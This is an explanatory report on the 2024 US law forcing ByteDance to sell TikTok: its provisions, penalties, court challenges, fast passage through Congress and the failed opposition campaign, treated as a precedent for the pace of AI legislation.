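# The 2024 TikTok Divest-or-Ban Law as a Precedent for Fast AI Legislation

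## What did the TikTok law require, and of whom?

President Joe Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, or TikTok law, on 24 April 2024. It gave ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok, 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, American companies would have to stop carrying the app. Congress passed the law within 50 days of the bill's introduction, the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and a year later a joint venture with mostly American owners took over the business. People who want Congress to act quickly on artificial intelligence and people who fear that it will can both find support in this history. How well it serves as a precedent for AI legislation depends largely on what the law required, and of whom.

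### The app and the two official worries

TikTok is a short-video app that opens on the "For You" page, a feed that an algorithm assembles from what the user has watched, followed and commented on. The app had more than 170 million users in the United States and over a billion worldwide, according to *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court ruling that upheld the law. Its American operator, TikTok Inc., is headquartered in California. The ultimate parent, ByteDance Ltd., is registered in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Beijing. ByteDance owns the recommendation algorithm and maintains it in China.

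American officials worried first about data. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on the bill, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), cites press accounts that TikTok gathers users' precise location, phone contacts, private messages and viewing history. Many American apps gather similar data, but the committee was concerned about Chinese law, above all the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges any organisation to assist the intelligence services and to keep that assistance secret if asked. The committee wrote that, as of March 2024, TikTok employees in Beijing could still access American users' data. A presidential order of August 2020 had already listed the uses that officials feared: tracking federal employees, compiling dossiers for blackmail, and corporate espionage.

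Officials also feared that Beijing could make ByteDance promote or bury material shown to Americans without anyone outside the company detecting it, because whoever runs the algorithm decides which videos spread.

Both worries concern what the Chinese state could do. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to spy through the app because it had better ways to get the same information. The Supreme Court did not require proof that China had already spied through the app.

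Two gentler remedies had failed by then. In 2020 President Donald Trump tried to restrict the app under emergency powers, and federal courts blocked him for exceeding them. ByteDance then spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with the executive branch. Its own proposal, Project Texas, would have stored American data in the United States with a trusted third party while the algorithm and source code stayed in China. Officials decided that this left the risk in place, because ByteDance would still be running the software. Congress therefore wrote a law about ownership. It says nothing about which videos TikTok may show, and it sets no general privacy standard. (A separate act in the same package barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to adversary countries.)

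### Which apps the law covers

The TikTok law is short, and its full text is in the U.S. Code. It sets out two ways for an app to become a "foreign adversary controlled application".

Congress used the quicker route for TikTok. The law names ByteDance and TikTok, along with their subsidiaries and successors under adversary control, so no official had to make a finding about them, and the 270-day period began when Biden signed the law. It covers every app that ByteDance operates, which is why Apple's January 2025 notice announced the withdrawal of "TikTok and ByteDance Ltd. apps".

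The general designation power is slower. It lets the president add other apps, provided that several things are true of the company behind them:

- It runs a website or app on which people create accounts to make, share and view content, and on which users can see what other users have posted.
- It had more than one million monthly active users in at least two of the three months before the president's decision.
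- The app's primary purpose is something other than posting product reviews, business reviews or travel information.
- A foreign adversary controls the company.

The president must also determine that the company presents a significant threat to national security. He must first publish a notice and, at least 30 days before the determination, send Congress a public report with a classified annex. The report must describe the specific concern and the assets the owner would have to sell. This procedure did not apply to TikTok, because Congress had made the decision itself.

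The first condition covers only services whose users see one another's material. A service that shows each person only their own material falls outside the general power, regardless of who owns it or how many people use it.

The law defines a "foreign adversary" as any of four countries: North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. It takes this list from a section on military purchasing that deals with magnets and tungsten (U.S. Code, 2022). Because Congress wrote the list, a president cannot add countries to it alone.

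A company counts as under adversary control if it meets any one of three tests. The first is that it is domiciled, headquartered or legally registered in one of the four countries, or has its principal place of business there. The second is that persons from those countries together own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. The third is that it is subject to the direction or control of such persons. ByteDance is registered in the Cayman Islands, but it meets the first test because its headquarters is in Beijing.

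Congress also specified that if a court struck down the provision naming TikTok, the president could still designate the app through the general procedure.

### Whom the prohibitions bind

The law's central prohibition applies to companies that help a covered app reach Americans. App stores may not distribute, maintain or update the app for users in the United States. Internet hosting companies may not provide the storage and computing that keep it running there, and the law defines hosting broadly enough to include cloud services and domain name servers. The law does not directly order ByteDance to sell anything, but it exempts the app from these prohibitions once ByteDance completes a qualifying sale.

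The companies with the most to fear from the law were therefore American ones that had no part in the dispute. Apple and Google run the two large app stores. The journalist Charlie Savage, reporting on letters that the Justice Department later sent to companies that deal with TikTok, also listed Akamai, Amazon, Digital Realty Trust, Fastly, LG Electronics USA, Microsoft, Oracle and T-Mobile. Targeting these intermediaries is a practical way to reach a foreign owner, because they have assets in the United States and few of them would risk a ruinous penalty to keep one customer. The government doesn't have to collect a fine in Beijing or persuade a Chinese company to obey.

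ByteDance had one direct duty. Before the prohibitions took effect, it had to give American users, on request, a machine-readable copy of their account data, including posts, photos and videos. Users had no duties, since the law bars the Attorney General from pursuing individuals for using a covered app.

### The deadline and the one extension

The 270 days ran from the law's signing on 24 April 2024 to 19 January 2025, the day before the next president took office. The version the House committee approved in March allowed 180 days. If signed on the same date, it would have set a deadline of 21 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election.

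The president could postpone the deadline once, by no more than 90 days, to 19 April 2025 at the latest. To do so, he had to certify to Congress that he had identified a path to a qualified divestiture, that there was evidence of significant progress towards it, and that binding legal agreements were in place to complete it within the extra time. The third condition was the hardest to certify honestly, because the parties had to have signed contracts already.

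TikTok maintained that even 270 days would not make a sale possible. TikTok (2024) wrote in its petition to the courts that "in reality, there is no choice" between selling and shutting down. The government did not dispute that a sale within the deadline was commercially infeasible, so the Supreme Court treated the law as an effective ban on the app in the United States. Supporters had presented the law as a rule about ownership, and formally it was one, but it was in effect a ban for any owner who could not sell by the deadline.

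### What counts as a qualified divestiture

A sale satisfies the law only if the president determines two things about it, through a process that involves several government agencies.

The first is that no foreign adversary will control the app afterwards. The 20 per cent line allows the old owner to keep a smaller stake, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the joint venture. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) says that a stake under 20 per cent would not amount to control under the statute. That reading is a little generous, because the ownership line is one of three alternative tests. A company that takes direction from a Chinese shareholder is under adversary control however small the shareholding.

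The second requirement is that the sale rule out any operational relationship between the app's American business and its former affiliates under adversary control, including cooperation on running a content recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. These two examples match the two official worries almost exactly. This requirement also makes the sale much harder than an ordinary one, because the feed is most of what makes TikTok worth buying, and a buyer cannot rely on the seller to keep running it.

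Missing the deadline did not close this door. The prohibitions lapse whenever a qualified divestiture takes place, even after they have come into force.

The president makes both determinations. The law sets no standard of proof for them and does not describe the interagency process. Biden filled part of that gap in July 2024 with a memorandum that delegated his powers under the law to the Attorney General and created a committee of seven senior officials to set the procedure. A later president could change this with another memorandum.

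### The penalty, worked through

An app store or hosting company that breaks the prohibition faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 multiplied by the number of users in the United States who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result of the violation. If one company were responsible for all of TikTok's American users, the calculation would be:

$5,000 × 170,000,000 users = $850,000,000,000

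The $850 billion is a ceiling. A court could set a lower sum, and each company is liable only for the users its own violation served. Even so, a hosting firm that kept the app running for one million people would risk a $5 billion penalty. The maximum penalty for failing to hand over account data is $500 per affected user, or $85 billion if every American user were affected.

Only the Attorney General can bring these cases. The wording is partly mandatory, since the Attorney General "shall" investigate potential violations and, on finding one, "shall" pursue enforcement. But the law does not let competitors, users or members of Congress sue a company that ignores it, so enforcement depends on an official whom the president can fire at will.

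The threat can outlast a president's term, though. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a briefing for Congress on the ruling, government lawyers told the justices that the Attorney General has five years to act on a violation. A company that served TikTok in January 2025 could face action until January 2030, a year into the next presidential term.

### Where and when to challenge the law

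Congress allowed challenges to the law only in the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), one step below the Supreme Court. Federal cases normally begin before a trial judge, and opponents of a law can often choose among districts. Challengers had 165 days from enactment, until 6 October 2024, to contest the law itself, and TikTok filed after 13 days. Challengers have 90 days to contest any later action or determination under the law.

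The 90-day limit is now disputed in a case before the D.C. Circuit. Two software engineers with shares in TikTok's competitors petitioned the court on 5 March 2026 to declare the joint venture deal unlawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argues that the petition is late because the last reviewable action was on 25 September 2025, when Trump approved the plan by executive order. The petitioners count from 22 January 2026, when the deal closed, which would put them well within the limit.

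### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

- 6 August 2020: Trump signed an order to restrict dealings with TikTok's owner.
- Later in August 2020: Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American TikTok assets.
- Autumn 2020: Federal courts blocked the first order's restrictions before they took effect.
- 19 February 2021: The D.C. Circuit paused the case over the sale order so that the parties could negotiate.
- December 2022: Congress banned TikTok from federal government devices.
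- 5 March 2024: Sponsors introduced the TikTok bill in the House.
- 13 March 2024: The House passed it by 352 votes to 65.
- 20 April 2024: The House passed a revised version with a foreign aid package, by 360 to 58.
- 23 April 2024: The Senate passed the package by 79 to 18.
- 24 April 2024: Biden signed it into law.
- 7 May 2024: TikTok and ByteDance challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit.
- 6 December 2024: The D.C. Circuit upheld the law, as Fortune (2024) reported.
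- 17 January 2025: The Supreme Court upheld it too.
- 18 January 2025: TikTok blocked its American users.
- 19 January 2025: The prohibitions took effect, and TikTok began restoring service.
- 20 January 2025: Trump ordered 75 days of non-enforcement, the first of several such orders.
- 25 September 2025: Trump approved the joint venture plan as a qualified divestiture.
- 22 January 2026: The joint venture deal closed, as Berg reported in *TikTok Seals Joint Venture Deal For US Operations* (2026).
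- 5 March 2026: Two investors challenged the deal in the D.C. Circuit.
- 16 July 2026: The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the device ban no longer covered the American app.
- 10 August 2026: The White House budget director lifted the device ban in Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026).
- November 2026: The investors' case remained open in the D.C. Circuit.

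## How did the bill become law 50 days after it was introduced?

Congress passed the TikTok law quickly because its sponsors had spent about a year agreeing on a text, checking it with government lawyers and lining up votes before the public knew there was a bill. House leaders then put the bill into a foreign aid package so that it didn't have to pass the Senate on its own. The sponsors could also learn from earlier failures, since the federal government had been trying to separate TikTok from ByteDance for about three and a half years when they introduced the bill on 5 March 2024.

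### The emergency order of August 2020

Trump's first order, on 6 August 2020, relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that presidents use mainly for sanctions. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Trump had declared an emergency in May 2019 over foreign adversaries' communications technology in general. The August order applied that emergency to TikTok and required the Secretary of Commerce to specify which transactions with ByteDance would be illegal.

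In September 2020, the Secretary of Commerce published five prohibitions on TikTok. The first, due to take effect on 27 September, barred app stores from distributing or updating the app. The other four, due to take effect on 12 November, barred companies from hosting the app, delivering its content, carrying its traffic under direct contracts or using its code in other software. Congress prohibited the app store services and hosting again in 2024, in similar words. The method of banning TikTok therefore changed little in four years, and in 2020 the courts had objected that the president had no authority to use it.

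That objection came from exceptions in the emergency powers statute. From the beginning, the statute gave presidents no power over personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Congress widened the exceptions in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. This change, known as the Berman Amendment, bars presidents from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as publications, films and photographs. In 1994 Congress added that this exception applies regardless of format or medium of transmission.

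Three TikTok creators sued in Pennsylvania, including Cosette Rinab, who had 2.3 million followers and earned between $5,000 and $10,000 for each video she made for a brand. The government argued that its prohibitions covered only dealings between businesses and affected users only incidentally. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania said Congress had rejected this argument when it put the word "indirectly" into the statute. The prohibitions would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with one another and with the rest of the world. The court blocked all five prohibitions on 30 October because of that effect, regardless of the government's purpose.

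TikTok brought its own case in Washington. The judge blocked the app store prohibition on 27 September, the day it was due to take effect, and the other four prohibitions on 7 December. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the government's view that purpose matters, but looked for that purpose in the government's own documents. The government had given its two concerns, data and propaganda, as reasons in both the president's order and the Commerce Department's memorandum. It meant to address both by shutting down the app, so it was indirectly regulating what users sent each other.

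The government also argued that the exception for personal communications did not cover TikTok posts because they are worth money to TikTok. The judge answered that telephone calls are worth money to telephone companies too, and the statute lists such calls among the communications it protects.

Both rulings were preliminary injunctions, which courts grant when a challenger is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judges enforced limits that Congress had placed on the president and did not rely on the First Amendment. Congress could override those limits by passing a law.

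Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, opposed the TikTok bill. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record for 13 March 2024, he said that people had described the Berman Amendment to him as a gap in the law, but that he considered it a feature. Congress had given presidents wide power over commerce with hostile countries and had deliberately withheld power over the flow of information. Bishop was right that the bill departed from this principle, though most of his colleagues thought it was worth doing.

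### The sale order and Project Texas

No court blocked Trump's second order, issued on 14 August 2020. It resulted from a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agency heads that examines foreign acquisitions for security risks. ByteDance had bought the app Musical.ly and relaunched TikTok in America in 2018. The committee began asking questions in 2019 and concluded on 1 August 2020 that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the risks. The order required ByteDance to sell by 12 November. The committee extended the deadline twice, to 4 December, while ByteDance challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit.

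The Biden administration inherited both disputes. The court paused the case over the sale order in February 2021. In June, Biden withdrew the emergency order and asked his agencies to recommend executive actions and legislation against apps controlled by foreign adversaries. Meanwhile, his officials negotiated with TikTok over the security agreement at the centre of Project Texas.

By TikTok's count, which the D.C. Circuit later recorded, the talks involved at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges in which officials asked the company questions. In its last draft, submitted in August 2022, TikTok offered to put its American operations under a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, whose senior managers the government would have to approve. Oracle, the American software company, would inspect the source code, including the recommendation engine. In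 certain circumstances the government could order TikTok to shut the app down in the United States, a power TikTok called a "kill switch".

The draft sorted American users' data into three classes. ByteDance could receive "protected" data, such as passwords and other identifying information, only under limited-access rules. It could freely receive "public" data, meaning whatever users chose to show others, and "excepted" data, which included certain agreed data fields and anything users had authorised TikTok to share.

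Officials rejected the draft because ByteDance would still be running the software. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce later explained that engineers in China would continue to update the recommendation algorithm and would need data about American users to do so. Officials also did not trust ByteDance and its new subsidiary to keep to the agreement, and did not think the government had the access or staff to catch violations. This last objection was probably the hardest for TikTok to meet, because further promises from the company would not give the government more inspectors.

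TikTok carried out parts of the plan anyway. The executive branch concluded that only a sale would be enough, but it had no working legal means of forcing one because the emergency order was no longer in effect and the sale order was held up in court. Officials who had spent two years on Project Texas therefore had reason to want Congress's help.

### What Congress had managed by 2023

Congress had passed one measure against TikTok, a December 2022 ban on using the app on federal government devices. By then the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security had already banned it from their devices, and many states had banned it from state devices. The federal ban did not restrict ordinary users. It became law as part of a huge year-end spending act. Members attach other measures to such "must-pass" bills because Congress cannot easily let them fail.

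Attempts to go further failed in the Senate. The RESTRICT Act, a broader bill on technology from adversary countries, stalled in 2023. In late March of that year, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the Senate to pass a nationwide TikTok ban by unanimous consent. This procedure skips committee work, debate and a recorded vote, but a single objection defeats it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on free speech grounds. Hawley could still have sought an ordinary vote, but that would have taken floor time, which the Senate's leaders control and did not offer.

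### A year of private drafting

House members introduced the bill in the same month. The most detailed account of how it passed is The New York Times' *Thunder Run* (2024), based on interviews with 15 lawmakers, aides and officials who had worked on the bill. The Dispatch's *How a Bipartisan Group Overcame the Odds* gives a similar sequence of events. Both accounts depend heavily on people who wanted the bill to pass, and the office of Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, republished the Times article in full. The accounts may therefore overstate how much the sponsors' strategy mattered compared with luck.

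In March 2023 Scalise met Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, to discuss a bill on TikTok. That month her committee also questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, at a public hearing. Scalise and McMorris Rodgers then consulted Republicans on several other committees. To outsiders, little seemed to come of the hearing. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission who had long warned about the app, told The Dispatch that TikTok thought the danger had passed.

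By August the group had decided to route the bill through the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired it, and Krishnamoorthi, from Illinois, was its senior Democrat. The two parties worked together unusually well there, so a draft from this committee was more likely to attract Democrats than one from the Republican leadership. The select committee could develop a text, but Energy and Commerce had jurisdiction and would have to approve it. The Energy and Commerce chair had been part of the plan from the first meeting, which removed a common source of delay.

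The group still had fewer than 20 key members in November 2023, when it brought in the Justice Department and the staff of the National Security Council. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco personally took part. Two administration officials told the Times that the administration agreed to support a bill partly because it considered Project Texas inadequate.

The administration influenced the bill in two ways. White House officials wanted ByteDance to sell the app rather than see it banned, partly because so many Americans liked it. That preference gave supporters their main argument in the House debate, where at least six of them said that the bill did not ban TikTok. The Justice Department advised on wording that could survive a First Amendment challenge. TikTok had used its users' speech rights against earlier restrictions, and the department's lawyers explained how to counter that argument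 on national security grounds. This early advice was useful because the same department would have to defend the law in court.

Bishop saw the department's involvement as a reason to vote no. He complained that its "technical advisers" had designed the bill to get around legal challenges, and he pointed to the clause that sends every challenge to the D.C. Circuit within a fixed time.

The department also helped find votes. A Republican aide told The Dispatch that the sponsors had always expected enough Republican votes, and that once the department supported the bill, it called Democrats. Monaco met members individually and warned them that TikTok could be used to disrupt American elections.

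Members had been hearing about the threat in private for some time. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce listed seven briefings on the subject between March 2023 and February 2024, and it described five of them as classified:

- 22 March 2023: the House Intelligence Committee and the leaders of Energy and Commerce (classified).
- 26 April 2023: the Senate Commerce and Intelligence Committees (classified).
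- 5 June 2023: staff of the Senate Banking Committee and of House Energy and Commerce (classified).
- June 2023: a session open to every member of the House (classified).
- 15 November 2023: the Senate Intelligence and Commerce Committees (classified).
- 18 January 2024: the House select committee on China.
- 29 February 2024: House Energy and Commerce.

The last briefing took place five days before the sponsors introduced the bill. The text was new to the members who voted in March, but many already knew the government's case.

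The sponsors kept the text secret. Bijan Koohmaraie, a lawyer in Scalise's office who helped drive the bill, told the Times that they did so mainly to keep lobbyists away. After Biden signed the law, TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, complained that Congress had written it in secret and rushed it through because Americans would object to it. Both men thought the bill would have been harder to pass if people had known about it earlier.

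### Eight days in the House

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi announced the bill on 5 March 2024 with the support of about 50 House members. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's chronology, *TikTok on the Clock* (2024), lists 20 of them as cosponsors at formal introduction. ProPublica's record of the bill's progress, *H.R.7521* (2024), lists 54 cosponsors in the end, 32 Republicans and 22 Democrats. Even 20 is a large number for a bill that nobody outside the group had seen the week before.

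The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2024), a staff memo sent out the same day, scheduled a markup for 7 March. In a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House. Members had two days to study a bill that most of them would be voting on for the first time.

House rules normally require a week's notice before a hearing. The chair and the senior minority member can waive the week if they agree that there is good cause, and McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, did so. McMorris Rodgers said the committee had recently used this exception only a few times, at the start of a new Congress, according to the hearing transcript, *Legislation to Protect American Data and National Security from Foreign Adversaries* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2024). The hearing opened at 10:05 a.m. and was public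 for 16 minutes, until members voted 43–0 to go into closed session and left for a secure room to hear from intelligence and law enforcement officials.

Pallone used some of that time to say that he was disappointed by how rushed the process had been, that Democrats would have liked longer with the text, and that the bill raised "very complex constitutional concerns". The committee was holding a hearing only because he had asked for one. But he also said he had serious concerns about TikTok, and by the afternoon the classified session had evidently satisfied him and everyone else who voted. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 without amendment, while TikTok users, prompted by the app, were calling congressional offices to oppose it.

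Trump came out against the bill on the same day, which caused some panic among its Republican supporters. Scalise said he urged Trump to reconsider. Republicans in both chambers told The Dispatch that Trump never lobbied their colleagues to vote no, so his opposition hardly went beyond public statements.

House leaders brought the bill to the floor on 13 March under a procedure called suspension of the rules. It limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no amendments from the floor, but the bill needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting. Leaders generally reserve it for measures with broad support, because a bill with an ordinary majority would fail. The calculation for the TikTok bill was:

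352 for + 65 against = 417 members voting

417 × 2/3 = 278 votes needed

The sponsors had 74 votes to spare. Republicans supported the bill 197 to 15 and Democrats 155 to 50, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of March 13, 2024* (2024). One other member voted "present", which did not count either way. Republican votes alone would have left the bill 81 short, so this route required the months spent winning over Democrats. In return, the sponsors got a vote within days on a text that opponents could not amend.

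The short timetable was deliberate. House aides nicknamed it the "thunder run", and one told The Dispatch that the aim was to pass the bill before it lost political momentum.

### Through the Senate with foreign aid

The Senate received the bill on 14 March and referred it to the Commerce Committee, where it stalled. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, was considering changes, as was Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee chair. Senators wanted to give ByteDance more time and to set out the government's security concerns in the text, so that courts could see why Congress had acted. Supporters in the House feared that such revisions would take months, and that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, would be reluctant to give floor time to a bill that might annoy young voters in an election year.

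Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave the bill's supporters a way around the committee. In mid-April he set out to pass aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, but Ukraine aid was unpopular with part of his own party. To secure enough votes, he added a set of bills that Republicans liked, including the TikTok bill. He would not have included it if he had expected it to lose him votes.

Cantwell's office asked for several edits, and the House accepted one, which lengthened the time for a sale from six months to nine. The April text also added the president's 90-day extension. The House did not add the statement of security concerns that senators had wanted. The longer deadline also had a political benefit because it fell after the presidential election. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told The Dispatch that nothing would happen before the election and that he expected no political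 impact.

On 20 April the House passed the part of the package that contained the TikTok bill, the 21st Century Peace Through Strength Act, 360 to 58. The Senate then took up all the parts together. Rewriting the TikTok provisions there would have held up military aid to three partners and sent the package back to a House that had only just managed to pass it. The Senate approved the package 79 to 18 on 23 April, and Biden signed it the next day.

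These last two votes are weaker evidence of lawmakers' views on TikTok than the March vote. The House bill of 20 April also contained other measures, and the Senate package was mainly about foreign aid. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican who had campaigned against TikTok since 2019, voted no because the package lacked border security measures. Other senators may have voted yes despite the TikTok provisions. The House vote of 13 March was the only floor vote in either chamber on the TikTok bill alone.

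### Four ways to measure the speed

The answer to how long the law took depends on the starting point.

| Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, 5 March 2024 | House passage, 13 March 2024 | 8 days |
| Introduction, 5 March 2024 | Signature, 24 April 2024 | 50 days |
| First drafting talks, March 2023 | Signature, 24 April 2024 | About 13 months |
| First executive order, 6 August 2020 | Signature, 24 April 2024 | About 44 months |

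The House passed the bill 8 days after it was introduced. This is the most striking figure but the least informative, because House leaders, the relevant committee and the administration had already agreed on a text, and because it excludes the Senate, where earlier attempts had failed.

The usual figure of 50 days is the right one for questions about public scrutiny, because that is how long TikTok, its users and civil liberties groups had between the bill's introduction and its becoming law. It is an odd measure of legislative work, though, because the bill spent 38 of those days, from 13 March to 20 April, waiting for a way through the Senate. The stages before and after that wait took 12 days in total. If Johnson had not needed votes for foreign aid in April, the bill might have waited much longer, and people would probably not cite it as an example of fast legislation.

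The 13-month figure covers choosing a committee, writing the text, getting the Justice Department's advice, briefing members and winning votes. Krishnamoorthi said that the negotiations took about a year. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican on the Energy and Commerce Committee, said in a March 2024 interview that the House had been working on the matter for over a year; his committee excerpted the interview in *In the News* (2024). The start date is a little arbitrary, because the first talks were about whether to have a bill, and drafting came later. But even counting from November 2023, when the Justice Department joined, the process took more than five months.

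The United States took 44 months to pass a law after a president formally declared TikTok a threat. That is the right figure for judging the government's overall response, but it overstates the work involved, since for much of that time the Biden administration was pursuing a negotiated agreement and Congress had no TikTok bill close to passing. Those years still helped the sponsors, because the 2020 rulings had shown them that an emergency order would not work, and Project Texas had persuaded the administration that an agreement would not work either.

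A claim that Congress can legislate fast should normally use the 13-month figure. The 50-day figure is fair only if the sponsors already have the text, legal advice and administration support in place when they introduce the bill. An AI bill that met those conditions before a crisis could plausibly move as quickly as the TikTok bill, if a must-pass bill came along at the right time. If its sponsors began drafting only after the crisis, the TikTok case suggests it would take about a year.

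## Why did opposition from users, the company and civil liberties groups fail?

The opponents started late and had less public support than one might expect from TikTok's 170 million users. Because the sponsors had kept the text secret, TikTok and the civil liberties groups had only eight days to organise before the House voted. Frequent users, who had the most to lose, made up about an eighth of American adults. TikTok also fought almost alone, since other large technology companies either stood to gain from the bill or did little to stop it.

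### The calls of 7 March

TikTok's best-known response came on Thursday 7 March, two days after the bill was introduced and a few hours before the House committee voted on it. According to CBS News' *TikTok told users to contact their representatives*, some users received a notification that morning urging them to speak up against a "TikTok shutdown". It led to a page where they could enter their zip code to get a link to call their representative. TikTok claimed in the message that Congress was planning a "total ban" that would strip 170 million Americans of their right to free expression. It sent another prompt the next day.

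Reports of the number of calls vary widely. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* quotes a Washington Post article in which congressional aides described hundreds of calls to individual offices, at times more than 20 a minute. Some offices switched off their phones. Aides in other offices told Semafor of as many as 50 calls. The office of Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, counted more than 900, according to a BBC report that The Financial Gazette reprinted.

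Many of the callers were children. A Republican aide told The Dispatch that some were as young as six or seven, and a few callers threatened to hurt themselves or members of Congress. Some staff dismissed the callers as pranksters or people who didn't understand the bill, according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*.

Other companies had used their apps this way. In 2015, Uber showed New Yorkers a fake wait time to illustrate what a proposed cap on drivers would do, and urged them to email the mayor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *TikTok floods Congress with complaints over a potential ban*). Critics could accuse Uber of self-interest, but not of acting for a foreign state. TikTok's critics feared that a Chinese-owned app could steer American politics, and TikTok had just shown it could get a great many Americans to phone Congress within hours.

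The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) wrote to TikTok's chief executive on 11 March, calling TikTok's message deceptive because ByteDance could keep the app available by selling it. The message did leave out the option of a sale, but its description of the bill's effect proved fairly accurate, since the Supreme Court later treated the law as an effective ban.

### Did the calls backfire?

The sponsors say the calls hardened votes against TikTok. When The Dispatch asked Krishnamoorthi how many votes TikTok had lost because of the campaign, he answered "a lot." Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) also linked the committee's 50–0 vote to members' anger. Pallone had complained that morning about the rushed process, so something during the day plausibly made wavering members more willing to vote yes.

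The classified session that members attended that day may also have swayed them, and nobody can now separate its effect from that of the calls. Most of the members who said the calls had proved their point had already made up their minds. Krishnamoorthi had co-written the bill and Dunn was an original cosponsor. Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican who told The Spectator that the campaign "proved critics right", had opposed the app for years. About 50 House members had publicly backed the bill before TikTok sent its first notification, and the administration had helped to draft it.

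The bill passed the House with 74 votes to spare, so the calls could have decided the outcome only by turning at least 75 members from no to yes. The Dispatch's account, which is sympathetic to the sponsors, does not name any member who switched this way.

The calls more plausibly had an indirect effect. Jerry Nadler of New York, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, at first meant to vote yes. He explained in Communications Daily's *House Approves TikTok Divestment Bill With Bipartisan 352-65 Vote* that the 50–0 vote in the Energy and Commerce Committee had suggested its members "must know what they're doing". If anger at the calls helped make that vote unanimous, it may have influenced members outside the committee. The calls probably enlarged a majority that the sponsors already had, and they won TikTok no votes in the committee.

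### TikTok's lobbying and advertising

ByteDance reported spending $2.68 million on in-house lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, a company record, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area. By late April, TikTok had also spent more than $4.5 million on television and digital advertisements against the legislation and more than $400,000 on outside lobbying firms, bringing the total to about $7.6 million.

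The Daily Dot's *TikTok marks biggest lobbying year ever* (2025) puts ByteDance's lobbying spending at $10.36 million in 2024, up from $8.74 million in 2023. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) gives a slightly lower 2024 total of $10.2 million. The company's lobbyists were also well connected. One of them, Michael Meehan, had been chief of staff to Cantwell, whose Senate committee held the bill for a month.

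TikTok's opposition failed partly because of its message. Michael Beckerman, who ran the company's government relations, had previously led a trade association for internet companies, and he continued to stress small businesses and the economy. Several people told Axios (2024) that lawmakers mainly wanted answers about China. TikTok's arguments would have suited an American company facing a privacy or competition bill, but they did not address who controlled ByteDance. Nathan Leamer, a consultant who had worked for the bill's passage, said that TikTok had dismissed the China connection and relied only on the First Amendment.

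Beckerman blamed bad information from the administration and pressure from competitors. He also said TikTok had fought off earlier bills but had no hope once House leaders attached this one to foreign aid. He had a reason to play down his own mistakes, but his point about foreign aid is sound. Lobbyists can often stop a bill by persuading a committee chair to delay it. Once this bill had bypassed Cantwell's committee, TikTok's access to the Senate helped it much less.

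### Which American companies gained, and which kept quiet

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stood to gain because Instagram competes with TikTok for short videos and advertising. *Meta Shatters Lobbying Record as House Passes TikTok Ban* (Shaw, 2024) reported that Meta spent $7.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, above its previous quarterly record of $5.4 million. Meta's spending that quarter was nearly three times ByteDance's.

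There is little evidence that Meta paid to get rid of a rival. Meta's filing did not mention the TikTok bill, and the company had denied lobbying on a TikTok ban. Shaw notes that the filing listed data security and election integrity, two of the main themes in the case against TikTok, but Meta had its own reasons to discuss both in an election year. TikTok was also of some use to Meta as a competitor, because Meta could point to the app when regulators accused Meta of being a monopoly.

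Snap, another rival for young users, spent a record $420,000 on lobbying in the same quarter, according to Axios (2024), whose review of the disclosures doesn't tie the money to TikTok. Axios also found that Apple was lobbying on app store and competition bills. Apple and Google would have to remove TikTok from their stores or risk enormous penalties, yet neither appears to have campaigned against the bill. Complying would probably have cost them little, since they only had to stop distributing one company's apps. Google also owns YouTube, which could expect to gain some of TikTok's viewers.

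Elon Musk, the owner of X, was an exception and publicly opposed the bill. Some of his supporters worried that a president might use the law against X because Musk did so much business in China. J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, told The Dispatch that he thought this argument was "bogus" but that the bill might still be too broad. The sponsors could tolerate Musk's opposition as long as the rest of the industry did not get involved.

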